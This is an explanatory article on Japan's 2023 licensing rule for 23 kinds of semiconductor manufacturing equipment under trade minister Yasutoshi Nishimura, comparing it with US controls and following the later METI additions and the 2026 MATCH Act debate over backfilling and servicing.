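# Japan's 2023 export controls on chipmaking equipment under trade minister Yasutoshi Nishimura

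## The minister, the ministry and the American request

On 31 March 2023 Japan's trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, announced that companies would need a government licence to export 23 kinds of advanced chipmaking equipment. The rule took effect on 23 July 2023, about nine months after the United States restricted sales of such machines to China.

A country whose engineers can design advanced chips, such as those that train artificial intelligence (AI) systems, may still be unable to produce them, because only a few countries build the necessary machines. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the latest machines for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light to print the finest chip patterns (Allen and Goldston, *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, 2025). American firms dominate several other kinds of equipment. Japanese firms sell machines for almost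 every stage of production, and for some stages Chinese factories have few other suppliers.

### The machines and their makers

A chip factory builds circuits layer by layer on a silicon disc called a wafer, repeating a small set of operations. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) groups the 23 kinds of equipment by those operations, which DIGITIMES lists as cleaning, film formation, heat treatment, exposure, etching and inspection. Cleaning removes particles and chemical residue from the wafer. Film formation, or deposition, adds a very thin layer of metal, insulator or silicon. For exposure, or lithography, the factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive resist and projects light through a mask that carries the circuit pattern (EUV light reflects off the mask instead). Etching then removes the film not covered by resist. Heat treatment, or annealing, repairs crystal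 damage and changes the properties of the films. Inspection machines find flaws in wafers and masks. Mask flaws matter most because they repeat on every chip the mask prints.

About ten Japanese companies sell equipment that the rule covers, according to Hyuga and Furukawa's *Japan tightens exports of chip gear*. Tokyo Electron, the largest, makes coating, deposition, etching and other machines. Screen makes wafer-cleaning tools, and Lasertec makes testers for EUV masks. Nikon makes immersion lithography machines, an older type that prints with deep ultraviolet light through water and can still produce fairly advanced chips.

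In 2019, Dutch and Japanese companies together held more than 99% of the world market for lithography machines, which project patterns onto wafers, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a March 2023 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The analysis put China's leading lithography company, SMEE, more than fifteen years behind the Dutch and Japanese companies.

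### METI and the law it works under

METI writes Japan's export control lists and grants licences under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949, in which Article 48 covers goods and Article 25 covers technology. The Act does not name specific machines. A cabinet order sets out broad categories, and a METI ordinance supplies the technical detail (Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang, 2023, *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*). The cabinet order already had an entry for semiconductor manufacturing equipment, so METI could add the 23 items by amending its own ordinance, without needing a vote in the Diet, Japan's parliament. One METI division handles policy and legislation, another examines licence applications, and a third inspects companies and advises exporters.

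The lists cover dual-use items, meaning goods or technologies with both civilian and military uses. Many entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on common control lists for arms and dual-use items by consensus, so any member can veto a change. CSIS reported that Russia, a member that has faced technology sanctions since its invasion of Ukraine, had made clear that it would block any change to the list. According to the same analysis, the Wassenaar entry on lithography machines covered EUV models but not immersion models. A government that wanted to go further therefore had to act outside the group. Article 48 lets Japan do that where an export would obstruct "the maintenance of international peace and security", and Allen and Goldston note that Tokyo cited this authority for the 2023 rule.

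American pressure had shaped the Act before. In 1987 US intelligence discovered that the Japanese company Toshiba Machine was supplying the Soviet Union with milling machines for submarine propellers, in breach of the Cold War export regime that preceded Wassenaar. The machines were dual-use, since a shipyard can also cut freighter propellers on them. Japan heavily amended the Act in response to complaints from Washington and other allies.

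### The people involved

Nishimura became trade minister on 10 August 2022, two months before the American rule. *Yasutoshi Nishimura*, a short biography from the intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, lists industrial competitiveness among his other portfolios. He was therefore responsible both for licensing exports of chipmaking machines and for the strength of the industry that sells them.

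Nishimura served under Prime Minister Fumio Kishida, who met President Joe Biden in January 2023, shortly before the decisive talks in Washington. Sanae Takaichi, prime minister since October 2025, was then Kishida's minister for economic security. Her part in the equipment rule is hard to establish. At a press conference on 14 February, recorded in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023), Nishimura named her as the main colleague with whom he would discuss security clearances, a system for vetting people who handle sensitive information. He did not mention her in his answer on chip equipment.

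Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, led the January talks for the United States, according to Madhani (2023). Gina Raimondo headed the Commerce Department, and Alan Estevez, one of her under secretaries, ran its Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes American export rules. Their Dutch counterparts were Prime Minister Mark Rutte and Trade Minister Liesje Schreinemacher, whose government announced its own equipment controls in March 2023.

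Nishimura left office on 14 December 2023, when Kishida replaced four ministers over a political funds scandal in the ruling party's Abe faction that was unrelated to export controls. Ken Saito succeeded him, as Nippon.com reported in *Abe Faction Kickbacks Scandal Forces Four Changes to Kishida Cabinet* (2023). Yoji Muto followed on 1 October 2024 and Ryosei Akazawa on 21 October 2025. In October 2026, Akazawa, as minister, praised a Japanese-financed chip plant in New York State for which METI expected Tokyo Electron to supply equipment, according to Tuoi Tre News' *U.S. chip project significant for Japan-U.S. AI edge* (2026). He was still minister on 4 December, as Japan Today reported in *Japan to scrap loss-making Cool Japan Fund ahead of schedule*. Nishimura's successors therefore made Japan's later additions to the 2023 rule.

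### The American rule of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted China's access both to advanced chips and to the means of making them. The chip controls covered high-performance processors and goods for Chinese supercomputers. The equipment controls worked in two ways. Eleven types of machine that serve only to make advanced chips now needed a licence for any buyer in China. Other equipment, useful for old and new chips alike, needed one only if it was going to a factory that made chips beyond a set level. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gives the levels:

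- logic chips, which do the computing, at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, if they use non-planar transistors (a three-dimensional design);
- DRAM, or short-term memory, at 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, or storage memory, with 128 layers or more.

Officials would by default refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories past these levels, and would judge foreign-owned factories in China case by case. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's most advanced maker of logic chips. Its 14-nanometre plants faced refusal on both classes of American machine, while its 28-nanometre plants could still buy the general-purpose ones. The rule also barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese factories without a licence, even when no American goods were involved.

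Washington's stated reason was military. The bureau argued that China used such chips to build weapons of mass destruction and other advanced systems, to speed up military decisions and to monitor its own citizens. METI later wrote in *Trends in export and investment control policies by major countries*, a chapter of its 2024 white paper, that American chip policy had moved from seeking "relative superiority" to seeking "absolute superiority". That goal is broader than keeping particular goods out of military hands, which is how Nishimura would present Japan's own rule.

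Under its foreign direct product rule, the United States claims control over foreign-made goods that contain American technology or are produced with it. In October 2022, Washington applied a new version of the rule to advanced chips but not to the machines that make them, as Swanson (2023) reported in *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*. Japanese companies could therefore go on selling China equipment that their American competitors could not.

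### What Washington asked of its allies

American officials had been pressing Japan and the Netherlands to limit their exports well before the October 2022 rule, Swanson reported. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, had recommended that the three countries adopt a common presumption against licensing EUV and immersion lithography machines for China. The Dutch had stopped licensing EUV exports to China in 2019, so immersion machines were the harder question.

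CSIS infers the American reasoning from the structure of the market. China would probably need decades to replace American equipment on its own, but Japanese or Dutch help could get its factories running again in a year or two. Japanese and Dutch firms had previously seen little profit in challenging American companies in the product lines the Americans dominated, but with the Americans barred from China, sales there might have paid for the necessary research. The United States would then have lost revenue and gained competitors while hardly slowing China. On this account, it wanted Japanese and Dutch firms not to fill the orders American firms had to refuse, and their governments to stop exports of advanced lithography machines. The time estimates are CSIS's judgement. The worry about lost orders is better attested, since American companies were voicing it themselves.

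The Japanese and Dutch governments both worried that if their companies gave up Chinese customers, foreign competitors might take their place and in time erode their technical lead, Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson. CSIS also argues that the United States had acted first and alone partly to show allies that it would not ask them to bear costs it refused to bear itself.

### The understanding of January 2023

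On Friday 27 January 2023, Japanese, Dutch and American officials finished talks in Washington. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported the same day that they had reached an agreement. Its unnamed sources expected no public announcement and thought the legal changes could take months. Another unnamed person told Madhani about the agreement, but the White House spokesman John Kirby declined to confirm it. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word, since the parties had yet to settle some details. CSIS thought the governments were probably keeping quiet to make Chinese retaliation less likely.

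No government published a text of the understanding, so what is known about its contents comes from anonymous sources. CSIS's sources confirmed that it covered advanced lithography machines and included a promise not to replace American suppliers. Silicon UK's *Japan Joins US, Netherlands, In Chip Export Restrictions To China*, citing Reuters, described its scope as equipment for chips below 14 nanometres. CSIS inferred that the lithography restrictions would cover immersion machines but not older types, because both the American thresholds and the 2021 recommendation suggested that dividing line. The inference was reasonable, but it could not be checked until Japan and the Netherlands published their rules.

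By the end of February, there were reports of a more concrete plan. Japan would amend a ministerial ordinance in the spring and would not name China, according to reports cited in *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), a client note from the law firm Mayer Brown.

### Nishimura's answer on 14 February

After the reported understanding but before the rule was published, a journalist asked Nishimura whether joining the Americans would harm Japan. The journalist said that China was the largest overseas market for Japanese chip equipment, and that the United States had already crushed Japan's chip industry once, through the two countries' semiconductor agreement in the 1980s. Nishimura replied that Japan "has not made decisions on any policy" to tighten controls on the equipment. Japanese companies had told METI that the American rule had no significant direct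 impact on them. He added that international peace and security required strict controls under the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, and that Japan would act in close contact with like-minded countries.

That answer does not directly contradict the January reports, because an understanding between governments is not yet a decision under Japanese law, and METI did not publish its draft until 31 March. But the denial was narrow, as Nishimura did not say that there had been no talks or that Japan had promised nothing, and he did not rule out the step he took just over six weeks later.

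Nishimura's aims are clearer from his account of the industry's decline, which the METI record gives at greater length. He said Japan's share of the chip market had fallen from 50% to about 10%. He mostly blamed Japanese companies, saying they had developed their technology behind closed doors, spread their engineers too thinly, failed to attract large investments and made little use of outside expertise. But he partly agreed with the questioner, saying the government of the day had held back from supporting big investments because Washington disliked Japan's industrial policy.

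Nishimura therefore wanted to rebuild the industry with partners, including the United States. He argued that no single country could afford the investment required and that the protectionist methods of the past would not work. The government had set aside 1.3 trillion yen in the previous year's supplementary budget to support advanced chips. Its policy included investing in Rapidus, a company founded in August 2022 with backing from eight Japanese firms to make cutting-edge chips in Japan. In April, Nishimura said Japan had to make advanced chips domestically to excel in AI and autonomous driving, The Japan Times reported.

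The questioner had treated export controls as sacrificing Japanese industry to American strategy. Nishimura's plan for that industry depended on good relations with the United States and Europe, so he had a commercial as well as a security reason to take the American request seriously. He never described the controls as given in exchange for help with Rapidus, and there is no evidence of such a bargain. When he announced the 23 items on 31 March, he told reporters that the move was not coordinated with the American restrictions, according to the BBC's *US-China chip war*.

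## What the 23-item rule requires and how METI justified it

METI published its draft on 31 March 2023, the day of Nishimura's announcement, and took public comments until 29 April. Nishimura issued the final version, Ministerial Order No. 25, on 23 May, and it came into force on 23 July. The order, METI's *輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令* (2023), amends an older ministerial order by adding entries to the technical specifications it lists for controlled goods and technology.

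### The legal form

The amendment changed the ministerial order that supplies the detail for two cabinet orders, the Export Trade Control Order for goods and the Foreign Exchange Order for technology. It left both cabinet orders and the law above them, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, unchanged. METI notices, which rank below the ministerial order, explain how to read particular terms and which kind of licence an exporter may use.

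The cabinet order for goods already had a category for semiconductor equipment, so METI only had to add detail to it. Nakagawa and colleagues count ten kinds of such equipment in the ministerial order before the amendment and 33 afterwards.

METI followed a routine procedure, but it listed the 23 items without prior agreement from Wassenaar or a similar group. Two of the same lawyers, 中川 and 張 (2023), point out in *日本の新たな半導体輸出規制改正の概要とその影響* that METI had previously listed goods only after such a group had agreed on them. They call a listing without that agreement extremely unusual, and suggest that Japan's whole system would change if METI made a habit of it.

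The order covers complete machines and their parts and accessories. METI's *「輸出貿易管理令別表第一及び外国為替令別表の規定に基づき貨物又は技術を定める省令の一部を改正する省令」等の改正の概要について* (2023), an official overview, adds the software that runs the machines and the technology needed to design or manufacture them.

### The 23 items

The overview sorts the items into six production steps. *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023), a summary by the Japanese export control body CISTEC (Center for Information on Security Trade Control), describes the machines in plainer terms.

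| Production step | Items | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 3 | Vacuum tools that strip residue and copper oxide; dry tools that clear the surface before the next step; wet cleaners that treat a wafer's surface before drying it |
| Deposition | 11 | Tools for layers of cobalt, tungsten, molybdenum, ruthenium, silicon and insulators, and for the reflective coating of EUV masks |
| Annealing | 1 | Vacuum tools that heat metal until it flows and closes gaps |
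| Lithography | 4 | Immersion scanners; coater-developers for EUV resist; protective covers for EUV masks, called pellicles; machines that make pellicles |
| Etching | 3 | Dry and wet etchers for three-dimensional chip structures; etchers for deep, narrow holes |
| Inspection | 1 | Testers for EUV masks and mask blanks |

Five of the 23 items are used only for EUV lithography. Chinese factories already could not buy EUV scanners, so these controls mattered to them mainly as an obstacle to developing their own EUV process. The control on immersion scanners, however, applied to machines that China was still buying.

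A scanner is a lithography machine that moves the mask and wafer together as it prints. The finest detail it can print depends on the wavelength of its light and on the numerical aperture of its lens, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. METI's entry covers scanners and similar machines with a wavelength of 193 nanometres or more if they meet this condition:

wavelength in nanometres × 0.25 ÷ numerical aperture ≤ 45

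For 193-nanometre light, the first two terms multiply to 48.25. A lens working in air cannot have an aperture above 1, so the result for a dry machine is always above 45. Water between the lens and the wafer allows a larger aperture, and an aperture of 1.35 gives a result of about 36. The formula therefore separates immersion machines from older types, as CSIS had guessed in March that the rule would do.

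In its comments on the draft, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その２―各論）* (2023), CISTEC asked METI to narrow this entry by adding a limit on overlay, which is how accurately a machine places one pattern on top of another. METI did not add one, so Japan's control applies to immersion scanners regardless of their overlay.

The entry for coater-developers sets no numerical threshold. These machines spread resist on the wafer before exposure, then bake and develop it. The entry covers equipment designed to do any of this with resist formulated for EUV light. CISTEC asked whether tools that also handle resist for 193-nanometre light would fall outside it. METI kept the draft wording. METI's accompanying notice, *「輸出貿易管理令の運用について」等の一部改正について* (2023), defines terms in several other entries but none in this one, so makers of tools that handle both kinds of resist still had no written answer.

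The wet-etching item covers equipment that can remove silicon germanium at least 100 times as readily as silicon. One branch of the dry-etching item uses the same ratio, and for that branch METI specifies that the test material must contain at least 30% germanium. The ratio is used because of the newest transistors, whose gate wraps around the channel that carries the current. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) explains that to build them, a factory has to etch sideways and remove one material while leaving the other in place.

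One of the deposition entries covers machines that fill narrow holes with cobalt or tungsten vapour from the bottom up. Exporters need a licence for these machines if they are designed to keep any void or seam in the metal to 3 nanometres or less. This threshold may cover more machines than it appears to. A company commenting on the equivalent American entry told the Bureau of Industry and Security that factories had for more than two decades used tungsten machines of this type to make chips at 90 nanometres and above.

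CISTEC raised a similar point about the whole list in its general comments, *貨物等省令一部改正による半導体製造装置の２３管理品目追加に関する意見（その１―全般）* (2023). It had heard that some of the 23 items are also used to make older chips, and it accepted that specifications could not always separate equipment for older chips from equipment for advanced ones. Nishimura's description of the equipment as "very advanced" is therefore more accurate for most of the list than for all of it.

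### Individual and bulk licences

The new entries are a list control, so any machine that meets the description needs an export licence, whoever the buyer is. Japan also has catch-all controls, which apply to unlisted goods when the use or the buyer raises a weapons concern.

By default, an exporter needs an individual licence for each transaction, but a company with sound internal controls can apply for a bulk licence that covers many shipments. A general bulk licence covers exports to Japan's most trusted partners. A special general bulk licence covers a wider set of destinations but requires a compliance programme. A specific bulk licence covers repeated sales to one established customer.

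Exporters can use one or both of the first two types for 42 destinations. According to CISTEC, these are the 42 Wassenaar members less Russia and Japan, plus Taiwan and Singapore. Neither type is available for about 160 other countries, including China. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported that exports to China would need individual permission. That is usually the case, but under METI's notice a company with a long-standing Chinese customer may apply for a specific bulk licence instead. The notice offers no bulk licence for North Korea and a few similar destinations.

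The notice controls design and manufacturing technology more strictly than the machines, allowing only a specific bulk licence for it even when it goes to the United States. A Japanese company can therefore ship a listed machine to an American factory under a general licence but cannot send the machine's blueprints under one.

Suppose a Japanese company sells the same listed wafer cleaner to a factory in South Korea and to another in China. The May 2023 notice has a separate column for South Korea, which allows a special general bulk licence. To get one, the company completes a METI compliance checklist and undergoes an on-site inspection, according to Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect*. It can then ship the cleaner and later ones like it without applying each time, though it may have to send METI its export records.

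For the Chinese sale, the company must apply to METI's headquarters unless it holds a specific bulk licence for that customer. It must identify the end user and the shipping route and supply documents such as the contract, the purchase order and drawings of the plant layout. METI may also ask for a certificate from the buyer stating what the machine is for. Officials then decide whether there is a risk of military use. If the Chinese factory later needs a controlled spare part, they consider that risk again.

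Good evidence for that decision is hard to get. CISTEC told METI that wafer cleaners are not themselves built into weapons. The concern is where the chips end up, which exporters can seldom trace, particularly when the military use is in command, communications or surveillance systems. Chinese law adds to the difficulty because companies may need official approval before sending information abroad about users and uses. CISTEC asked METI to rely on intelligence shared among allied governments rather than expect exporters to investigate. It also asked METI to publish a list of buyers of concern.

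Exporting without a licence can bring up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to one billion yen for a company (or five times the value of the goods, if that is more) and an export ban of up to three years, according to Hogan Lovells. But METI's control largely ends with the first export. If the South Korean factory resold its cleaner to China, Japanese law would not normally require a new licence, although METI can ask the exporter to agree to report such a resale.

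### Nishimura's case on 31 March

Nishimura presented the rule as a safeguard against military use. He said that advanced chips in military hands could threaten international peace and security, and that Japan, as a leading owner of the technology, had a responsibility to prevent this. The order itself contains no test for military use. Like list controls generally, it describes machines by what they do, and METI considers military use only when it examines an application.

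Nishimura was less convincing on why the danger had become pressing in 2023. CISTEC observed that the "advanced" chips in question were already five or six years old, and that the equipment for making them was circulating worldwide without licences. It asked METI which military capabilities now caused concern and what had changed. Both he and the official overview referred only to an increasingly severe security environment.

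He also argued that the rule complemented Wassenaar. He said Japan would work with partners to have the same controls adopted there, but would act in the meantime. The US Bureau of Industry and Security later gave much the same reason for its own additions, describing them as urgent enough to impose "pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement". Adoption was unlikely to come soon because Russia could veto any change.

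CISTEC doubted that the arrangement was the right framework for the controls. The arrangement's members had set out to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms and to keep weapons from terrorists, not to restrain a major power that wanted to change the international order by force. CISTEC suspected that Japan and its partners were trying to restrain such a power, and urged METI to explain this to the public. If CISTEC was right, METI was justifying a policy of deterrence on non-proliferation grounds.

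Asked whether he had China in mind, Nishimura said that the rule covered exports to all regions and that "we do not have any particular country in mind". The legal text partly supports him, since it requires a licence even for exports to the United States and treats China the same as some 160 other countries. According to 中川 and 張, METI had created the unfavourable group containing China before this rule, in 2022, and the notice placed the new machines in it alongside an earlier item.

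The rule was bound to affect countries unevenly. A journalist at the press conference put China's share of Japan's chip equipment exports at around 30%, which made it by far the most important customer outside the 42 favoured destinations. South Korea and Taiwan are both among the 42, and CISTEC welcomed this as a way to avoid obstructing the supply chain that Japan was building with its partners. The rule is neutral in that officials apply the same military test to every buyer, but METI decided in advance which destinations would face that test sale by sale, and the burden fell mostly on trade with China.

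Nishimura also insisted that the measure was "not an export ban but a control". Where officials saw no risk of military use, he said, exports would be "permitted as usual". A few minutes earlier, he had announced an actual ban on exports of industrial goods to Russia. Neither the order nor the notice requires officials to presume refusal, as the American rule did for Chinese-owned advanced factories. But METI kept wide discretion, and 中川 and 張 thought it might refuse in principle to license sales to Chinese companies on American blacklists. That would have brought Japanese practice closer to Washington's without changing the text.

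Nishimura said METI had been in touch with companies and understood that the overall impact on Japanese industry would be limited, but he gave no estimate. CISTEC was more worried, especially about machines that Chinese customers had already bought or ordered. If METI refused licences for spare parts and technical support, Japanese suppliers might be unable to maintain equipment they had sold and might have to cancel contracts. METI had not yet made those licensing decisions.

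According to METI's English record, Nishimura said the measure was "not intended to keep step with, or follow suit with," the American rule, because the two differed in content. He also said that he had personally exchanged views with the American and Dutch governments, and that METI had considered other countries' recent controls. CISTEC found the emphasis on a purely Japanese measure puzzling. In 2021, a METI advisory committee had recommended acting with like-minded countries and being cautious about acting alone. CISTEC supposed that Japan was anxious not to look like a follower because Washington had moved first.

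### The Japanese and American lists compared

The specifications are better evidence on that claim than the press conference. In October 2022 the United States put its new equipment controls in entry 3B090, which covered eleven types of deposition machine. CISTEC found that a single Japanese deposition item covered about 95% or more of that entry. Japan's other ten deposition items and its items for cleaning, annealing, lithography, etching and inspection were not in 3B090.

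The overlapping item follows the American text closely. Its ten sub-entries correspond to ten of the eleven American ones, in the same order, and the temperatures, pressures and combinations of metals match in detail. METI left out only a machine that deposits a thin layer of cobalt on top of metal wiring. The similarities are too close for METI to have written the list without consulting the American entry.

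Japan published its controls on the other 22 items before the United States did. In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security abolished entry 3B090, moved most of its contents into older entries and added many new machines, including a counterpart to each of the 22, effective 17 November. The two lists often use the same numbers, such as the 100-to-1 etching ratio, gas valves that switch in under 300 milliseconds, and a maximum of 685 degrees for growing silicon crystal layers. The bureau also dropped the cobalt machine that METI had omitted, after a commenter pointed out that it was widely used for older chips. In several entries it replaced "capable of" with "designed to" to avoid controlling older equipment by accident. METI's order already used the narrower wording.

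The American and Japanese entries for scanners still differ. The United States adopted the same formula as Japan but added the kind of overlay limit that CISTEC had wanted, so its entry covers only machines accurate to 2.4 nanometres or better. For the less accurate machines within that range, the bureau claimed authority over foreign-made scanners with any American content if they were going to be used to make advanced chips. It exempted machines exported from a country that had them on its own control list. Japan's broader entry appears to meet that condition, so by listing the scanners itself, Japan kept the power to decide on their export.

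The American and Japanese controls differ more in how they work than in which machines they list. The American equipment entries apply to China, Macau and other destinations under US arms embargoes, while Japan's apply to all destinations. The United States also controls unlisted equipment bound for an advanced Chinese factory and restricts what Americans may do there. The Japanese order does neither, and Japanese law does not stop Japanese citizens who live abroad from working in a foreign chip industry. CISTEC preferred the Japanese approach because an exporter can check a machine against a list more easily than find out what a factory makes.

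The bureau did not credit Japan for the new entries. It said that it had placed them alongside similar equipment to make compliance easier, and that it expected international controls to follow. The dates therefore show only that Japan published its list first. Washington may have copied it, or both governments may have worked from a common list they discussed around the time of the January talks. A common list seems more likely because it would explain the borrowing in both directions. Nishimura was right that his rule differed from the American one of October 2022, but the shared specifications make it hard to believe that Japan drew it up alone.

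## Washington's case that the rule was too narrow, and Japan's later additions

By the end of 2023, Japan and the United States controlled largely the same kinds of machines. In 2026, American lawmakers complained mainly that Japan's list doesn't cover ordinary tools going to advanced Chinese factories or the maintenance of machines already there.

### The American complaint

Suppose a Chinese factory making 14-nanometre chips wants a deposition tool that is on neither the American nor the Japanese control list. An American company needs a licence because of where the tool is going, and officials would normally refuse it. A Japanese company needs no licence unless a catch-all control applies. The factory therefore buys from the Japanese company, and the American company loses the order. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from Senator Pete Ricketts' office, calls this "backfilling"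 and announces a bill to close such gaps.

The second gap is servicing. American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to service machines in advanced Chinese factories, but Tokyo Electron and ASML still are, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. Both companies station full-time staff at Chinese factories to calibrate tools, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Restricting new sales does little to stop production on machines bought earlier if their makers keep them running. ChinaTalk reports that some experts think the machines would be unusable within a year without servicing.

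Japan has some control over servicing because its 2023 rule also covers parts for the listed machines. But a technician already working in China who installs unlisted parts probably does not need METI's permission.

Ricketts, a Republican senator, also complained that Chinese buyers use front companies to get around controls aimed at named firms. This weakens the American rules more than Japan's, since a Japanese exporter needs a licence for a listed machine whoever the Chinese buyer is. Japan, however, has no stated policy of refusing the licence.

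The differences between the two sets of rules are well documented, and Japanese companies have an incentive to take orders that American companies must decline. It is less clear how often they do so, and the senators' announcement gives no figure for orders that moved from American to Japanese suppliers.

### Why Japan held back

From the start, Japanese officials had worried about losing Chinese customers to foreign competitors, and CISTEC had worried that suppliers might have to break contracts. CISTEC also thought exporters would find a rule based on the factory harder to follow than a list.

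A ban on supplying or servicing advanced Chinese plants would also have been hard to reconcile with Nishimura's claim to have no particular country in mind.

The likely benefit of controls also differs between Japanese and Dutch machines. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese etching and deposition tools are already at or near the level needed for advanced chips, though they may be slower and Chinese firms would struggle to make enough of them quickly. Chinese lithography is much further behind. Losing ASML's machines could therefore set China back for years, whereas losing Tokyo Electron's etchers might mainly shift orders to Chinese competitors. This weakens the case for asking Japan to give up those etcher sales, but not the case for controlling Nikon's immersion scanners, which are already on Japan's control list.

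### Nishimura's forecast and the sales figures

Nishimura had predicted that the controls would have a limited effect on Japanese industry, but news reports said China accounted for 33% of Japanese companies' overseas sales of chipmaking equipment in fiscal 2021 and about 30% of Japan's exports of the equipment.

The trade was still large three years later. In an April 2026 statement published by Senator Pete Ricketts's office, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, called chipmaking equipment Japan's second-largest export to China. McGuire was endorsing the bill and had reason to stress the size of the trade, but a ranking of exports is easy to check. The ranking suggests that Nishimura was broadly right about the industry as a whole. It also supports the American case, because if the rule costs Japanese exporters little, it may not be keeping much equipment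 from Chinese factories.

Export totals are not enough to judge how well the rule works because they combine several kinds of sale. Chinese factories may buy early because they expect tighter controls, which raises sales temporarily and lowers them later. They also buy tools for making older chips, and the rule does not cover most of those tools. Neither kind of purchase means that METI is approving listed machines for advanced plants. Checking that would require METI's licence decisions, broken down by machine and buyer.

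Figures for servicing are even weaker. ChinaTalk says that servicing tools in China provides as much as 25% of an allied company's income, but does not name the company. If income means sales, the company is unlikely to be ASML, because China accounts for only about 20% of ASML's net sales, including new machines, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*.

### What METI added after July 2023

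METI kept extending its controls under Nishimura's successors. On 8 September 2024 it began to require licences for four more items: scanning electron microscopes for examining chips, technology for the newest transistors, circuits that work at extremely low temperatures, and quantum computers. Only the microscopes are chip factory tools, while the other items concern what engineers can design or build with advanced chips and related technology.

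A larger set of changes took effect on 28 May 2025. The press counted 21 items, but some are unrelated to chips, so adding all 21 to the original 23 would overstate the growth of the equipment controls. In November 2025 METI announced another item covering programmable chips, whose circuits a customer can configure after manufacture. This item again controls chips rather than the equipment used to make them.

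Two other changes in 2025 relate more closely to the American complaint because they concern buyers and uses. METI revised its End User List, which names foreign organisations that raise weapons concerns. On 9 October it also widened the catch-all control. Previously, a company selling unlisted goods to a country such as China needed a licence on conventional-weapons grounds only if METI told it to apply. For certain sensitive goods, the company itself must now check the buyer and the intended use.

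The wider catch-all control could cover some tools that the list misses, but the exporter still has to consider whether the goods will contribute to weapons. The American rule applies if the factory makes advanced chips, which is a much easier condition to meet. A Chinese plant making advanced phone processors would be covered by the American rule but might well fall outside the Japanese control. METI narrowed the gap over unlisted tools without adopting Washington's approach, and none of its additions amounts to a general ban on servicing.

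### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can act without Japan's agreement. Under the foreign direct product rule, an etcher that Tokyo Electron builds in Japan and ships straight to China could need an American licence because of the American technology in it.

In 2024 American officials used the prospect of such a rule to press Japan and the Netherlands for tighter controls. When Washington extended the rule to chipmaking equipment that December, it exempted both countries. Japanese companies could keep exporting under METI's licences, but the United States could withdraw the exemption.

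According to ChinaTalk, Washington made no substantial update to its equipment controls after December 2024, and the Trump administration even considered loosening some controls. The pressure on Japan in 2026 therefore came mainly from Congress.

### How the MATCH Act would work

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would legally require the US government to act on the 2024 threat. Ricketts and Andy Kim, a Democrat, lead the bill in the Senate, and Michael Baumgartner, a Republican, leads it in the House.

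Baumgartner (2026) offered the most detailed version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, in June for the House's annual defence bill. Within 90 days of enactment, American officials would identify the Chinese factories that warrant control and "key chokepoint" equipment, broadly the machines that China cannot make in volume to a comparable standard. They would also have to consider components, including lasers, optics and power generators.

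Meanwhile, they would ask allied governments for two controls. The first would cover chokepoint equipment going anywhere in China, with a presumption against granting licences and a licence requirement for servicing. It would exempt existing factories that foreign companies own and run. The second would apply similar restrictions to almost anything going to the key Chinese factories, whether or not it counts as chokepoint equipment.

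After 240 days, officials would have to certify that every allied supplier had complied or give Congress a list of those that had not. For countries on the list, the Commerce Department would have to impose American controls, either directly or by restricting the American components that foreign machines need. The text mentions removing existing exemptions for allied countries, which would end the protection Japan received in 2024.

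Few Japanese machines would fall outside the amendment, which covers foreign goods made with American technology, goods with any controlled American content, and goods containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology, software or equipment. Practically all modern equipment contains such chips, so the last category alone could cover most of what Tokyo Electron sells. A company that defied the controls could face fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology, according to ChinaTalk.

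Japan could comply without naming China in its own law. The text allows "other controls and licensing policies having the same practical effect", so METI might keep its neutral wording and refuse the relevant applications. Washington would then judge METI's licensing decisions as well as its published rules. If Japan complied and later relaxed its practice, American officials would have to restore their own controls within 60 days of finding that it had.

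Servicing would be harder to control. METI can add machines to the list by ministerial order, but work that Tokyo Electron's local staff do inside China may involve no export from Japan. Controlling that work might require amending the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which would need a vote in the Diet.

### The deadlines and the scope

The time allowed differs between versions. The *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft dated 27 March, gave allies 150 days, as did the senators' announcement a week later. *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (Baumgartner, 2026), offered in committee in April, raised this to 240 days, and the June amendment kept that figure. The House and Senate versions differed on this point, although ChinaTalk describes them as identical in substance.

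| Version | Date in 2026 | Time for allies to comply |
|---|---|---|
| House draft | 27 March | 150 days |
| Senate announcement | 2 April | 150 days, with a waiver if more time is needed |
| House committee substitute | 20 April | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |
| Amendment offered to the House defence bill | 16 June | 240 days, with one extension of up to 60 |

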